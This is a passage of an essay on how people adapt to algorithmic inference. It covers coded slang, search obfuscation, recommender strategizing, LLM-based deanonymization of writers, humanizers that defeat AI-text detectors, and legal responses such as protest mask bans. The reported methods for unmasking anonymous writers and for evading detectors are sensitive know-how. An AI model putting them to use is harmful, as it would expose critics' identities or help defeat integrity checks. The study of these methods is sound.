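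Coded words can distort counts of how often people discuss a topic. If people write 10,000 posts a month about suicide and start using "unalive" instead in half of them, a search for "suicide" will find half as many posts, even though people are discussing it just as much. This is easier to correct than silence because the posts still exist and better software can find them. Adding "unalive" to the search terms would fix the count. "Corn", used to mean "porn", is harder because a simple word search would also find posts about farming and cooking.

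Language models can use the rest of a sentence to tell whether "corn" means food or pornography. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested how well models detect coded language in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. They classified the ways people disguise meaning by how each one works, instead of why people use it, then compared models given this classification in their instructions with models given one of four older classifications or none. They conclude that a comprehensive classification of this kind gives models a stable basis for spotting new codes. This makes sense because slang changes quickly but the methods behind it recur. If a model's instructions explain that people replace words with rhymes, it may interpret "corn" correctly the first time the code appears.

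The test probably makes detection look easier than it is. People labelled the 2,000 posts by hand, so a code too obscure for them to recognise would have been labelled as ordinary language, and a model that missed it would have been scored as correct.

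## False searches, deliberate clicks and disguised writing

Some people try to change what their whole record shows, rather than hide a single word as someone does by writing "unalive". They send searches they don't mean, click "like" on songs they dislike or write in a style that isn't their own. Some want a system to learn nothing about them, while others want it to serve them better.

### Hiding a search among false ones

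TrackMeNot is a browser extension that hides the user's real searches among invented queries, which it sends to a search engine in the background. AdNauseam clicks on the advertisements it blocks, so that the user's record shows an interest in everything. Helen Nissenbaum helped create both obfuscation tools.

Anonymity tools try to cut the link between a person and her searches, while TrackMeNot leaves the link in place but makes it less useful by adding false searches. This works only if the search engine can't tell the false searches from the real ones, a condition that *TrackMeNot* (2011), a paper on the tool's design, calls query indistinguishability.

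Suppose the tool sends nine false searches for every real one, so that 10% of the user's searches are real. If the search company has a filter that keeps 95% of real searches and removes 95% of false ones, then out of 1,000 searches it keeps 95 of the 100 real ones and 45 of the 900 false ones. About 68% of what remains is real. If the user sent 99 false searches for every real one, the same filter would leave a set that is only 16% real. But the company could also improve its filter. At the original nine to one, removing 99% of the false searches would raise the real share from 68% to 91%.

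*Your Interests According to Google* (2016) describes two ways a search company can filter out false queries. The company can look for oddities in the query itself, such as a phrase nobody would type, or compare the user's whole profile with profiles it knows contain no false traffic. TrackMeNot's developers responded to the first method by making the tool's invented queries less obvious.

The second kind is harder to defeat. Suppose 20 of a woman's 100 real searches are about diabetes, and the tool spreads 900 false ones evenly over 900 topics. Diabetes comes up about 21 times and most other topics once, so the company learns of her interest without filtering out the false searches. The TrackMeNot paper offers a more modest goal for such cases, which is to let the search engine see a user's broad topics but hide which queries within them are genuine. This takes far fewer false queries, but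 a person with diabetes may care more about hiding the topic than the exact words.

*Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) reports a small test of how well four standard classifiers could separate 390 TrackMeNot queries from 1,002 real ones in a set that AOL published in 2006. The best classifier got 84% right and the worst 72%, but labelling every query real would also have scored 72%. Still, if the best classifier was equally accurate on both kinds of query, keeping only the queries it labelled real would raise the share of real searches in the nine-to-one example from 10% to 37%. A search company could also use other information, such as the time of each query and the user's earlier searches. But if the TrackMeNot queries were much newer than the AOL ones, the classifiers may have been partly separating old queries from new.

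Few people had adopted such tools by 2016. A browser that clicks on every advertisement is therefore unusual, and the false clicks can themselves become a cue, like the missing days in tracker data. A false query on the wrong subject can also get its sender into trouble, so TrackMeNot lets users restrict the topics.

### Teaching a music player

TrackMeNot users want to reveal less about themselves to search engines. Users of music and video services usually want their tastes known, but may not trust the service to infer them correctly. *Strategization* means choosing clicks, likes or viewing time to shape what an algorithm shows later. A platform can't easily detect it in its own data, because a "like" looks the same whatever the reason for it.

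Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to test whether listeners behave strategically. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. For the first, the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, they told a random third of participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another third that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. The player actually picked songs at random for everyone, so differences in the music can't explain differences in behaviour.

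People who heard that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, about 1.8 times as many (1.9 in the paper's abstract) as the 6.4 rated by people who heard that listening time mattered. Compared with people who had heard nothing new, the first group gave about three more ratings and the second about three fewer. But the second group did not clearly change how long they listened. There was weak evidence that some of them listened longer to their favourites and skipped other songs sooner.

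Participants may have been trying to please the researchers. Someone who hears that an algorithm tracks likes may press the button more just to be helpful. Cen and colleagues had a second experimental condition that helps address this problem. At the start of the study, they told a random half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the music people like in general. Neither description specified which actions the player recorded, and nobody saw both, so participants had little basis for guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

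The half who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds and clicked 6.9 more times on other controls, such as pause. They also spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some immediate enjoyment to get better music later. The people told about listening time rated fewer songs even though their instructions hadn't mentioned ratings, which also counts against the idea that participants were simply following instructions.

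These results make it unlikely that a wish to please explains everything, but they don't exclude it. Participants who heard that the study was testing an algorithm that learns their tastes may have thought that more feedback would make a better test. Also, if people adapted to get better songs, knowing what the algorithm tracked should have mattered most to those expecting recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong evidence that it did. They suggest that people kept a habit from real platforms of treating likes as the best way to communicate.

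In a survey afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it in daily life. ChatGPT classified the written answers ten times, on average labelling 47% as definite strategization, 28% as none and the rest as unclear. The 47% is rough because the classification varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and because the question itself gave examples of the behaviour.

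The answers are more informative about motives. One participant hated a Blink-182 song in the study but gave it a thumbs-up anyway, hoping for more punk. The "like" misrepresented the listener's opinion of the song but accurately reflected their taste. Another would leave a playlist of one genre running for a day or two. Several withheld information by not "liking" a song they enjoyed, in case more by the same artist followed, or by using private browsing for anything embarrassing. Others kept friends from searching on their phones.

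Much of this deliberate clicking helps the algorithm serve users, but some of it is outright sabotage. One YouTube user liked videos they disliked and left the room while the videos played, so that the site couldn't pigeonhole them. The platform receives the same kind of click in every case, and whether such clicks help or mislead it depends partly on whether its goals match its users'.

### How writing identifies its author

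People can also be identified by measurable features of their prose, a method called *stylometry*. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) groups these features into vocabulary, sentence structure, readability, meaning and overall style. The features include the share of words that appear only once, how subjective the text is and whether the writer makes jokes. It takes a combination of them to identify someone.

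In 2012 Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt studied whether people could evade programs that identify authors by their writing style. People with no training in stylometry could defeat the programs of the time by hiding their own style or imitating someone else's. But those programs chose from a limited number of candidates and needed samples of each one's writing.

Language models no longer need a list of suspects or samples of their writing to identify an author. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with neither of these aids and no web access, and asked who had written it. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or revealed who wrote which, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2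 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. On a sample of 2,000, the share rose to 76% when the researchers supplied the conference's public list of reviewers.

The model's confidence ratings make this more dangerous than the averages suggest. Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time on texts where it put its confidence at 25% or more. Someone trying to unmask a critic could ignore the low-confidence answers and act on the others.

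ICML reviewers are easy to identify, however, because they have usually published a good deal under their own names. Among Reddit users, Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, compared with 13% for people with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for those with none. Occasional posters are still fairly safe from this method, but prolific ones can't do much about it, since deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have already learned from them. People whose photos a company has already copied have the same problem.

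Style, subject matter and citations can all help identify a writer. In one test, Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 recent research papers and asked it to name two people who worked on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract instead. When it read the full text and had to say who wrote it, it named an author of 76% of the papers. Peer reviewers are also easier to identify when they cite their own work. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 80% of public reviews that included such citations, but only 17% of those that didn't.

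### Rewriting to hide the author

Software can now disguise a writer's style. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) combines three methods. One translates the text through a series of languages. Another uses a language model on the writer's own computer to rewrite the text in the voice of an invented person, then rewrite the result in the voice of a different one. The third paraphrases the text line by line. Each pass can remove more of the author's writing habits, but it can also distort the meaning.

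*Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) distinguishes rewriting to disguise an author's style from ordinary paraphrase, which may keep it. Desai and colleagues therefore told Gemini 4 Argon to make the style harder to identify while keeping the meaning. They had two models try to name the author before and after the rewriting.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
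|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 41% | 15–16% |
| Public peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10% | 7% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |
| Stories | Argon | 19% | 16% |

Rewriting did a lot to hide reviewers' identities but little to hide who wrote papers and stories, probably because a paper's argument or a story's plot survives a change of wording. It did least for the best-known writers. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 of the 34 stories by writers very familiar to it before rewriting, and an average of 27.5 after. The researchers didn't repeat the test with Fable 5.2, which was better than either model at naming authors, so the table may make rewriting look safer than it is.

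Imitation has also become easier. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, asked for two comments in that person's style, and then asked the same model who had written them. Among 166 accounts that the model knew well and could recognise from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the real user in 74 cases. No human judged the imitations, but the result suggests that a model's attribution is poor proof of authorship, because someone else could have used a model to frame the supposed author.

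### Facts that survive a change of style

Suppose a student writes online, "I sat my Highers last spring." The sentence gives no name, place or age, but the writer is probably a Scottish teenager, because Highers are Scottish school exams usually taken at 16 to 18. Working out such facts from ordinary text is called *attribute inference*. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) credits Staab and colleagues (2024) with showing that language models can infer age, gender, location and social class this way. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) notes that such guesses remain possible even after someone has removed all explicit identifiers.

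Enough facts of this kind can identify a person even if her writing style doesn't. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised what each user had posted, removed names and links, and gave the summary to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

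These users were easier to find than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator could find everything the models found. But an investigator who needs hours for each person will pursue only a few important targets, whereas the models cost $4 a person, so somebody could look up every critic of a company for a few thousand dollars.

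The best-known defence, also from Staab's group, uses two models. *GRASP* (2026) describes how one model guesses the author's attributes, the other edits out the clues behind those guesses, and the process repeats. The student's sentence might become "I took some exams last year." This is safer, but useless if she was asking for advice about Highers. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that such editing can ruin a text when done by a small model on the user's own computer. A larger model might do better, but she would then have to send her unedited text to the company that runs it.

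*Stop Tracking Me!* reports that its defence cut the accuracy of guesses about a writer's attributes from about 50% to below 5%. That figure applies to open models, where the method can use the model's inner workings. The writer, like someone using a face pattern computed on a public recogniser, cannot control which model an attacker will use.

### Writing to look human

Many writers now worry about AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote something. Schools use them to look for cheating. According to *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026), some universities set a score above which they may discipline a student.

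Students who use AI have a strong reason to disguise it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested a *humanizer*, a program that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. The humanizer reduced the detection rate for text labelled as AI-written to below 4%. AI editing that universities often allow, such as improving grammar, still triggered flags. The test used only two detectors and one humanizer, on 642 published abstracts rather than student essays.

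Humanizers also make a flag weaker evidence that an essay is AI-written. Suppose a language model wrote 100 out of 1,000 essays. A detector catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the 900 honest ones, which is 18 essays. That means 83% of the flagged essays are AI-written. If all the cheats use humanizers and the detector catches only 4 of them, it still flags the same 18 honest essays, so only 4 of the 22 flagged essays, or 18%, are AI-written.

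This problem almost disappears when the false-positive rate is low enough. Desai and colleagues ran the detector Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English texts that they trusted to be human-written, and it flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but Gemini 4 Carbon did nearly as well, flagging only one. Some other detectors are far worse. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) found false-positive rates from 0% to 100% across 13 detectors on academic writing by non-native speakers of English. Professional editing of the same manuscripts raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'.

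Students rarely choose the detector, and honest students have started to adapt. Techdirt (2026) describes a child whose essay was scored as 18% AI-written. After an afternoon of removing words and testing sentences one at a time, replacing "devoid" with "without" brought the score down to 0%. Das (2026), a high-school student, writes that he simplified his own work to avoid an accusation. TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes a student who had always written her own work but began running drafts through AI tools to check how likely they were to be flagged. Another subscribed to several AI services after a false accusation to learn how detection worked.

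This counts as gaming in Bambauer and Zarsky's neutral sense, although the aim is to prevent a mistake. The effort may also fail. Claire Krieger, a student at Fordham University, told the Wall Street Journal that she checks all her papers with AI detectors. To Vima's *students are humanizing their writing by putting it through ai* recounts that one detector flagged only some quotations from a book in an English paper. Her professor's detector then flagged a sentence that she says she wrote herself.

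It is hard to say how many honest writers do this. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which three-quarters of British students who use AI felt stressed about being wrongly flagged. A company that sells student support commissioned the poll, and students who feel stressed do not necessarily rewrite their essays. In *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit, detectors came up in 31.9% of students' discussions of AI and 20.4% of teachers'. Some students who had not been accused of anything feared they would be. Adults outside education have also begun to adapt. Pal's *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (2026) describes people rethinking their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation.

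When people adapt to a detector, changes in its detection rate are hard to interpret. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* gives one professor's results from running Pangram on old coursework. Pangram flagged none of 278 responses from before ChatGPT's release, 42% of a sample of 50 from autumn 2025, and 6% of another 50 from spring 2026. The flags alone can't show whether students went back to writing their own responses or found a good humanizer, or whether the drop came from a change in the students or the assignments.

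### Words that gave chatbots away

Some of this adaptation is visible in published papers. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of almost 1.3 million scientific papers posted online from 2018 to 2024. Words that ChatGPT overused, such as "delve" and "intricate", became much more common after its release. Other researchers published lists of these giveaway words in March and April 2024, and use of the words began to fall in April. But use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising.

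Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were still using language models but had learned to avoid the telltale words. Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, but Geng and Trotta argue that the drop would have come later if that model had caused it, because OpenAI released it only in May. The contrast with "significant" also fits their explanation, because the word is too ordinary to arouse suspicion and the paper that singled it out had attracted less attention.

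The timing is suggestive, but what any author did can't be determined from word counts. Some may have deleted "delve" from a chatbot's draft, and others may have stopped using it in their own writing for fear of what readers would think. Companies can also adjust a model between named releases. An author could also tell the chatbot to avoid certain words. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini not to use four of the listed words while revising abstracts, it used them less but didn't drop them completely.

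Such declines have since become harder to attribute to writers, because the models avoid the best-known giveaways too. Many readers now take the em dash as proof of AI, and *Who will speak for the em dash?* (Crick, 2026) traces its nickname, the "ChatGPT hyphen", to March 2025. But *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. An em dash is therefore evidence that a person, rather than Astra, wrote a text, and writers who remove their em dashes make their prose look more like Astra's.

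Other habits remain or have replaced the old ones. By Druck's count, explanations of what things aren't are 12 times as common in Astra's writing as in human writing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines the spread of antithesis, a related habit, in research papers on language technology. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 uses at least twice as often as people do.

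A detector that combines many small patterns should be harder to fool by hand, because a writer can search a draft for one notorious word but not realistically for thousands of patterns. Geng and Trotta recommend measuring language models' influence through common words for a similar reason. In the abstracts they studied, "is" and "are" were still becoming rarer at the end of 2024, apparently without authors noticing.

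## How institutions respond, and who pays

An institution can respond to gaming by adding thousands of small patterns to a detector. It can also hide its rule, retrain it, drop the cues that are easiest to fake, account for expected gaming in advance, or look for signs of the countermeasures people use to evade detection. Governments can ban those countermeasures. Each response has drawbacks, often including harm to people who have never gamed anything.

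### Keeping the rule secret

Secrecy is easy because the institution doesn't have to change its rule, but it works badly against people with the time and money to experiment. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) retells a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months. Once he had worked out the algorithm, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

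An ordinary borrower with one SIM card can't do this. She also can't find out how to qualify, or check whether a refusal was a mistake. Secrecy therefore works better against honest applicants than against professional fraudsters. European data-protection rules also limit secrecy by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

### Publishing a misleading rule

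An institution can go further and publish a rule it doesn't use. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, imagine a bank whose website lets people test their chances on one credit model while a private model makes the real decisions.

The health insurer's step counts show why such deception is tempting. The insurer's best honest rule had an error of 0.375. If it announces that steps no longer count but secretly gives them full weight, customers stop gaming, step counts match health again, and the error falls to zero. If customers then find out, they game the full-weight rule, and the error rises to at least 2.

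A false announcement can also change the trait itself. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues replace the coins in Perdomo and colleagues' example with borrowers, whose chance of repaying moves towards whatever the bank predicts. With the earlier numbers, group A would repay 70% of the time and group B 30% if the bank made no prediction, and the best honest forecast had an error of 0.183. If the bank publishes forecasts of 100% and 0%, the groups will repay 80% and 20% of the time. By privately predicting those rates, the bank reduces its error to 0.16, but group B repays less often than if the bank had published nothing.

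Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, an institution can gain from this kind of deception whenever its best honest rule is unstable, as the insurer's was. To test whether the fear of losing customers would keep an institution honest, they add a penalty that grows with the distance between the published rule and the real one. In their simulations, small penalties left the two rules far apart. Large penalties brought them together but reduced the institution's performance so much that it would have little reason to impose them on itself. They conclude that regulators need to protect users.

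The case for regulation is reasonable, but the model may make lying look easier than it is. It assumes that people keep believing the published rule, but a borrower who follows the bank's advice and is still refused has a reason to stop believing it, and she may tell others. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues acknowledge that people who query a system repeatedly may learn how it really behaves. Their examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often institutions lie.

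### Retraining and safer cues

An institution that relies on retraining learns about gaming from its own mistakes, which for a lender are unpaid loans. Retraining can also overshoot, as the insurer's swings between high and low weights showed. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with gaming costs they measured in Kenya, the retrained rule performed almost as well as their own method after about four rounds, then got worse. For one of the two traits they tried, it ended up less accurate than before any retraining. Retraining also hurts honest people who have spent a year building a record that the new rule doesn't count.

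An institution that drops the cues that are easiest to fake may lose its most informative ones. In the Kenyan data, the average battery level of someone's phone was among the best predictors of their income or intelligence, and also among the easiest to manipulate. Björkegren and colleagues found that removing such cues sometimes made the simulated rule less accurate, and in extreme cases left nothing useful. If an institution turns to cues people can't change, such as where they grew up, it gives them no way to qualify by improving.

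### A rule built on measured gaming costs

Björkegren and colleagues measured what gaming costs people, used the results to design a rule, and tested it on people who could earn money by fooling it. They wanted to imitate apps that lend money based on how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people to use their phones like a given type of person, such as a high earner.

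Researchers working with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi recruited 1,557 smartphone owners. Participants installed an app that ran for about 16 weeks and recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts and battery level. In some weeks the app paid everyone the same amount whatever they did, which showed their normal behaviour. In other weeks it paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings.

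These rewards showed how easily people could change each behaviour. The number of texts they sent responded 49 times as strongly to the rewards as the number of people they called during working hours. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. People who described themselves as good with technology found gaming 9% easier than others, and someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The behaviours that were easiest to change on average also varied most between people in how easy they were to change, and unequal gaming destroys information in Frankel and Kartik's model.

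The researchers then wrote two rules for each trait, with at most three behaviours in each. The *standard rule* used the behaviours that best predicted the trait when nobody had a reason to fake it. The *robust rule* minimised the error they expected after people had responded to it. The table shows the rules for income.

| Behaviour | Standard rule, cents per action | Robust rule, cents per action | Estimated cost of changing it |
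|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 | 0.480 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Texts sent or received from 6pm to 10pm | 0 | −0.121 | 0.057 |

In the model, changing a behaviour by *n* actions costs a typical person half the figure in the last column times *n*², in cents. Ten extra calls therefore take 24 cents' worth of effort, while ten fewer texts take less than 2 cents' worth. A person does best to stop when the next action would cost as much as it earns, which happens when *n* equals the payment per action divided by the figure in the last column. The standard rule should therefore lead people to send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035), and the robust rule, which penalises sent texts less, should lead them to send only about 3 fewer.

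In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for instance, high earners. The researchers assigned the standard or robust rule at random. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the weights and a calculator for their earnings. The next table gives the typical gap, in dollars, between what the income rule paid people and what it should have paid them.

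| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody gamed | 3.57 | 3.58 |
| Rule hidden | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| Rule disclosed | 3.68 | 3.48 |

Across all the traits tested, disclosure cut the standard rule's performance by 17% and the robust rule's by 6%. A 2020 version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, reported drops of 23% and about 8%. For income and intelligence, the two traits that the 2023 version covers in most detail, disclosure cut the standard rule's performance by only 3% and did not reduce the robust rule's.

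The loss from openness is smaller than the 17% suggests, because an institution that has to disclose its rule can also switch to a better one. Björkegren and colleagues compared a standard rule kept secret with a robust rule made public, and estimated the loss at less than 8%. This is evidence against institutions' claim that they can't explain their decisions without ruining them.

It isn't strong evidence, though. Each figure for a hidden or disclosed income rule comes from between 74 and 90 weekly records. The disclosed robust rule was 10 cents more accurate than the researchers expected it to be without gaming. Less gaming can't explain that, so chance may produce differences of about 10 cents, and the two disclosed rules were only 19 cents apart. Phone use also explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even without gaming, a rule based on it would have been only about 1%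 more accurate than paying everyone the same, and a lender with a more accurate score has more to lose from disclosing it.

The approach also takes time and money, because someone has to pay people to game the rules. Björkegren and colleagues tried asking 171 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to guess how participants would respond. The guesses generally overstated how easy gaming was and had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules built on the guesses still did much better than standard rules for one trait and about as well for the other. Measured costs can also go out of date. If a new service sent automatic texts for almost nothing, the robust rule would put too much weight on texts.

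### What honest people pay

A more accurate rule can be worse for the people it is meant to select. In Hardt and colleagues' school example, the threshold of 120 books made families with just over 100 buy more, although the school already wanted their children. Computer scientists use the terms *social cost* and *social burden* for what a rule makes qualified people spend to be selected.

The burden is unequal when some people pay more to change the same cue. Suppose books cost $10 for families near a bookshop and $20 for everyone else, and admission is still worth $200. With the threshold at 120 books, a family near the shop that owns 101 can buy the 19 more it needs to get in. A family that pays $20 a book will buy at most nine, so it must already own 111. Children from these families with 101 to 110 books at home lose places that the school wanted to give them.

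If the school lowers the threshold to 110, those children get in, but so do children near the bookshop whose families started with only 91 to 100 books. No single threshold gets both groups right. The school could set separate thresholds if it knew what each family paid for books, but it usually wouldn't know, and the families with cheaper books would object. Two 2019 papers, one by Milli and colleagues and the other by Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, examine how gaming affects fairness.

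An institution can design its rule to account for the effort people spend gaming it. Björkegren and colleagues found that giving more weight to participants' effort usually shifted their rule towards behaviours that were harder to manipulate. A company that cares only about accurate predictions has no reason to give this effort weight.

### Catching fakers or telling people how to qualify

An institution can also look for the countermeasure itself, as employers do when they search résumés for hidden text. This takes little effort if the signs are clear, but people with an innocent explanation may come under suspicion, and people who want to deceive the institution can switch to a less conspicuous method.

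*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) compares better detection with *recourse*, telling rejected applicants what they would have to change to qualify. In its model of a loan market, half the applicants are creditworthy and can spend 5 to make their applications look even better. The other half can spend 1 on faking their finances or 5 on improving them. A loan is worth 50 to an applicant, and the lender gains 10 if it is repaid and loses 50 if it isn't. Lenders choose to be moderate or strict, and over time everyone moves towards the choices that have had the highest payoff.

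If moderate lenders can't spot fakes, all the weaker applicants fake, and a moderate lender loses an average of 20 per applicant, so strict lenders take over. They turn away the fakers, but also creditworthy people who haven't paid to improve their applications. The table shows where the market ends up when each group starts evenly divided between its two options.

| | Moderate lenders miss fakes | Moderate lenders catch fakes | Strict lenders offer advice |
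|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | All strict | All moderate | About 65% strict |
| Creditworthy applicants | All pay 5 | None pay | All pay 5 |
| Other applicants | All fake | All improve | All improve |

Detection produces the best outcome for everyone, and the market reaches it from 96% of the starting points that Couto and colleagues tried. Advice gets weaker applicants to improve because strict lenders will now accept them if they do. It doesn't help creditworthy applicants, who still have to pay.

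Advice can spare creditworthy applicants the cost of improving their applications if the market begins with mostly moderate lenders and mostly honest applicants. The market then cycles around a mix in which 8% of lenders are strict and 20% of the weaker applicants fake. At that mix, faking saves an applicant 4 but loses an 8% chance of a loan worth 50, which is also 4 on average. If strict lenders become rarer, more of the weaker applicants fake, until bad loans make more lenders strict again. Creditworthy applicants don't improve their applications, because doing so would cost 5 and gain them only about 4.

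The comparison overstates the case for advice. Couto and colleagues present advice as an alternative for when perfect detection isn't possible, but they assume that strict lenders catch every fake, even after telling applicants what a good application looks like. In practice, applicants can use advice on how to qualify to work out what to fake. The model's costs and benefits are also invented, so it shows what could happen rather than what does.

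The same model gives another reason to be careful with retraining. In a version where 85% of applicants are creditworthy and a good loan earns 20, the market can also settle with moderate lenders who tolerate fakers. Lenders then earn 9.5 per applicant, compared with 17 if all were strict. When lenders adapted five times as fast, the share of starting points that led to this outcome rose from 30% to 52%, probably because quick lenders relax before creditworthy applicants have had time to improve their applications. Couto and colleagues treat this as faster retraining backfiring, but it backfires only for the lenders, since every creditworthy borrower saves 5.

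### Banning masks at protests

Masks are harder to counter with a software update than CV Dazzle was, so police have asked for legal powers against them instead. Since 29 June 2026, it has been a crime in England to hide one's identity in an area that police have designated around a protest. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that an inspector or more senior officer can designate an area if police reasonably believe that a protest there is likely to involve crime, or already has, and that the designation would help to prevent or control it. The maximum penalty is a month in prison and a £1,000 fine. The offence doesn't cover people who wear a mask for health, religious or work reasons.

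A designation lasts up to 24 hours. Police could extend it for another 24 under the bill that became the law, according to Whetton's (2025) commentary on the bill, *Legislating against concealing identity at protests*.

Police could already order people in certain areas to take off their masks. The government argues that this left a loophole, because someone could obey, walk to another area and put the mask back on. In written evidence to Parliament, the Home Office said the new offence is a response to concerns that some protesters cover their faces to avoid being identified while committing crimes.

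Scottish Legal News' *Police call for powers to remove face coverings* reports that the Scottish Police Federation sees "little point" in spending millions on live facial recognition if a criminal can cover his face. About 13 forces in England and Wales use the technology, and Police Scotland is considering it. The federation's general secretary, David Kennedy, wants any new Scottish powers to remove face coverings to include exemptions for religious, cultural, medical and occupational reasons.

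The civil liberties group Liberty opposes the English law. Liberty's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that the exemptions work only as a defence, so police could still arrest a woman for wearing a niqab, and she might have to explain her reasons at the station or in court. Liberty also says that some people feel safe at a protest only if they can hide from police surveillance or from opponents who might publish their personal details online.

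Much of the disagreement between police and Liberty is over whether to focus on masked protesters who commit crimes or on those who don't. The offence applies to both, because a designation depends on what somebody at the protest is likely to do, not on what each masked person intends. Someone who plans to break windows already risks more than a month in prison, so the ban may not deter him much, though it does let police arrest him before he starts. A peaceful protester who is afraid of being identified has to risk that or stay at home. Neither the factsheet nor Liberty's guide estimates the size of either group.

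Police have used the ban to prohibit masks at both an anti-immigration rally in southern England and the demonstration against it, according to AFP's *Masks banned at planned UK protests*. Protesters may respond with disguises that the law doesn't clearly cover. The offence concerns an "item" that conceals identity, and it's unclear whether that includes stripes of face paint that disrupt facial recognition but leave the wearer recognisable to friends.

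British law already has a similar rule for drivers, which makes it an offence to drive with an obscured number plate. But the state issues number plates so that it can identify vehicles. A mask ban treats a protester's face much like a number plate, at least inside the designated area.

### Restricting the inference

A law can also restrict what institutions infer, which removes the reason to game the inference. The European Union's AI Act bans most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Employers lose any useful information the software would have given them, and applicants no longer need to practice looking cheerful for it.

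Applicants benefit fully only if they know about the ban and trust employers to obey it. The applicants who forced a smile for the software would have done the same under a ban they had never heard of.

Britain has acted faster to restrict evasion than to restrict inference. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police facial recognition. The government announced these plans in November 2026, four months after the mask ban took effect.

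## Whether adaptation degrades what systems learn

Institutions train their systems on records of what people did, including what people did to influence an earlier system. A lender fits next year's model to this year's borrowers, and a video service retrains on clicks that some users chose in order to steer it. Successful inference might therefore spoil its own data. The argument has five premises:

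1. The system relies on a link between a cue and a trait.
2. Acting on the inference gives people a reason to change the cue.
3. People know enough to change it.
4. Some people can change it more easily than others.
5. The changed behaviour returns as data for training or evaluating the next system.

If all five premises hold, later systems learn from a weaker signal than the first one did. Each premise is true in some settings, but those about knowledge and unequal ability need rewording. Greater accuracy strengthens some premises and weakens others.

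### What accuracy does to each premise

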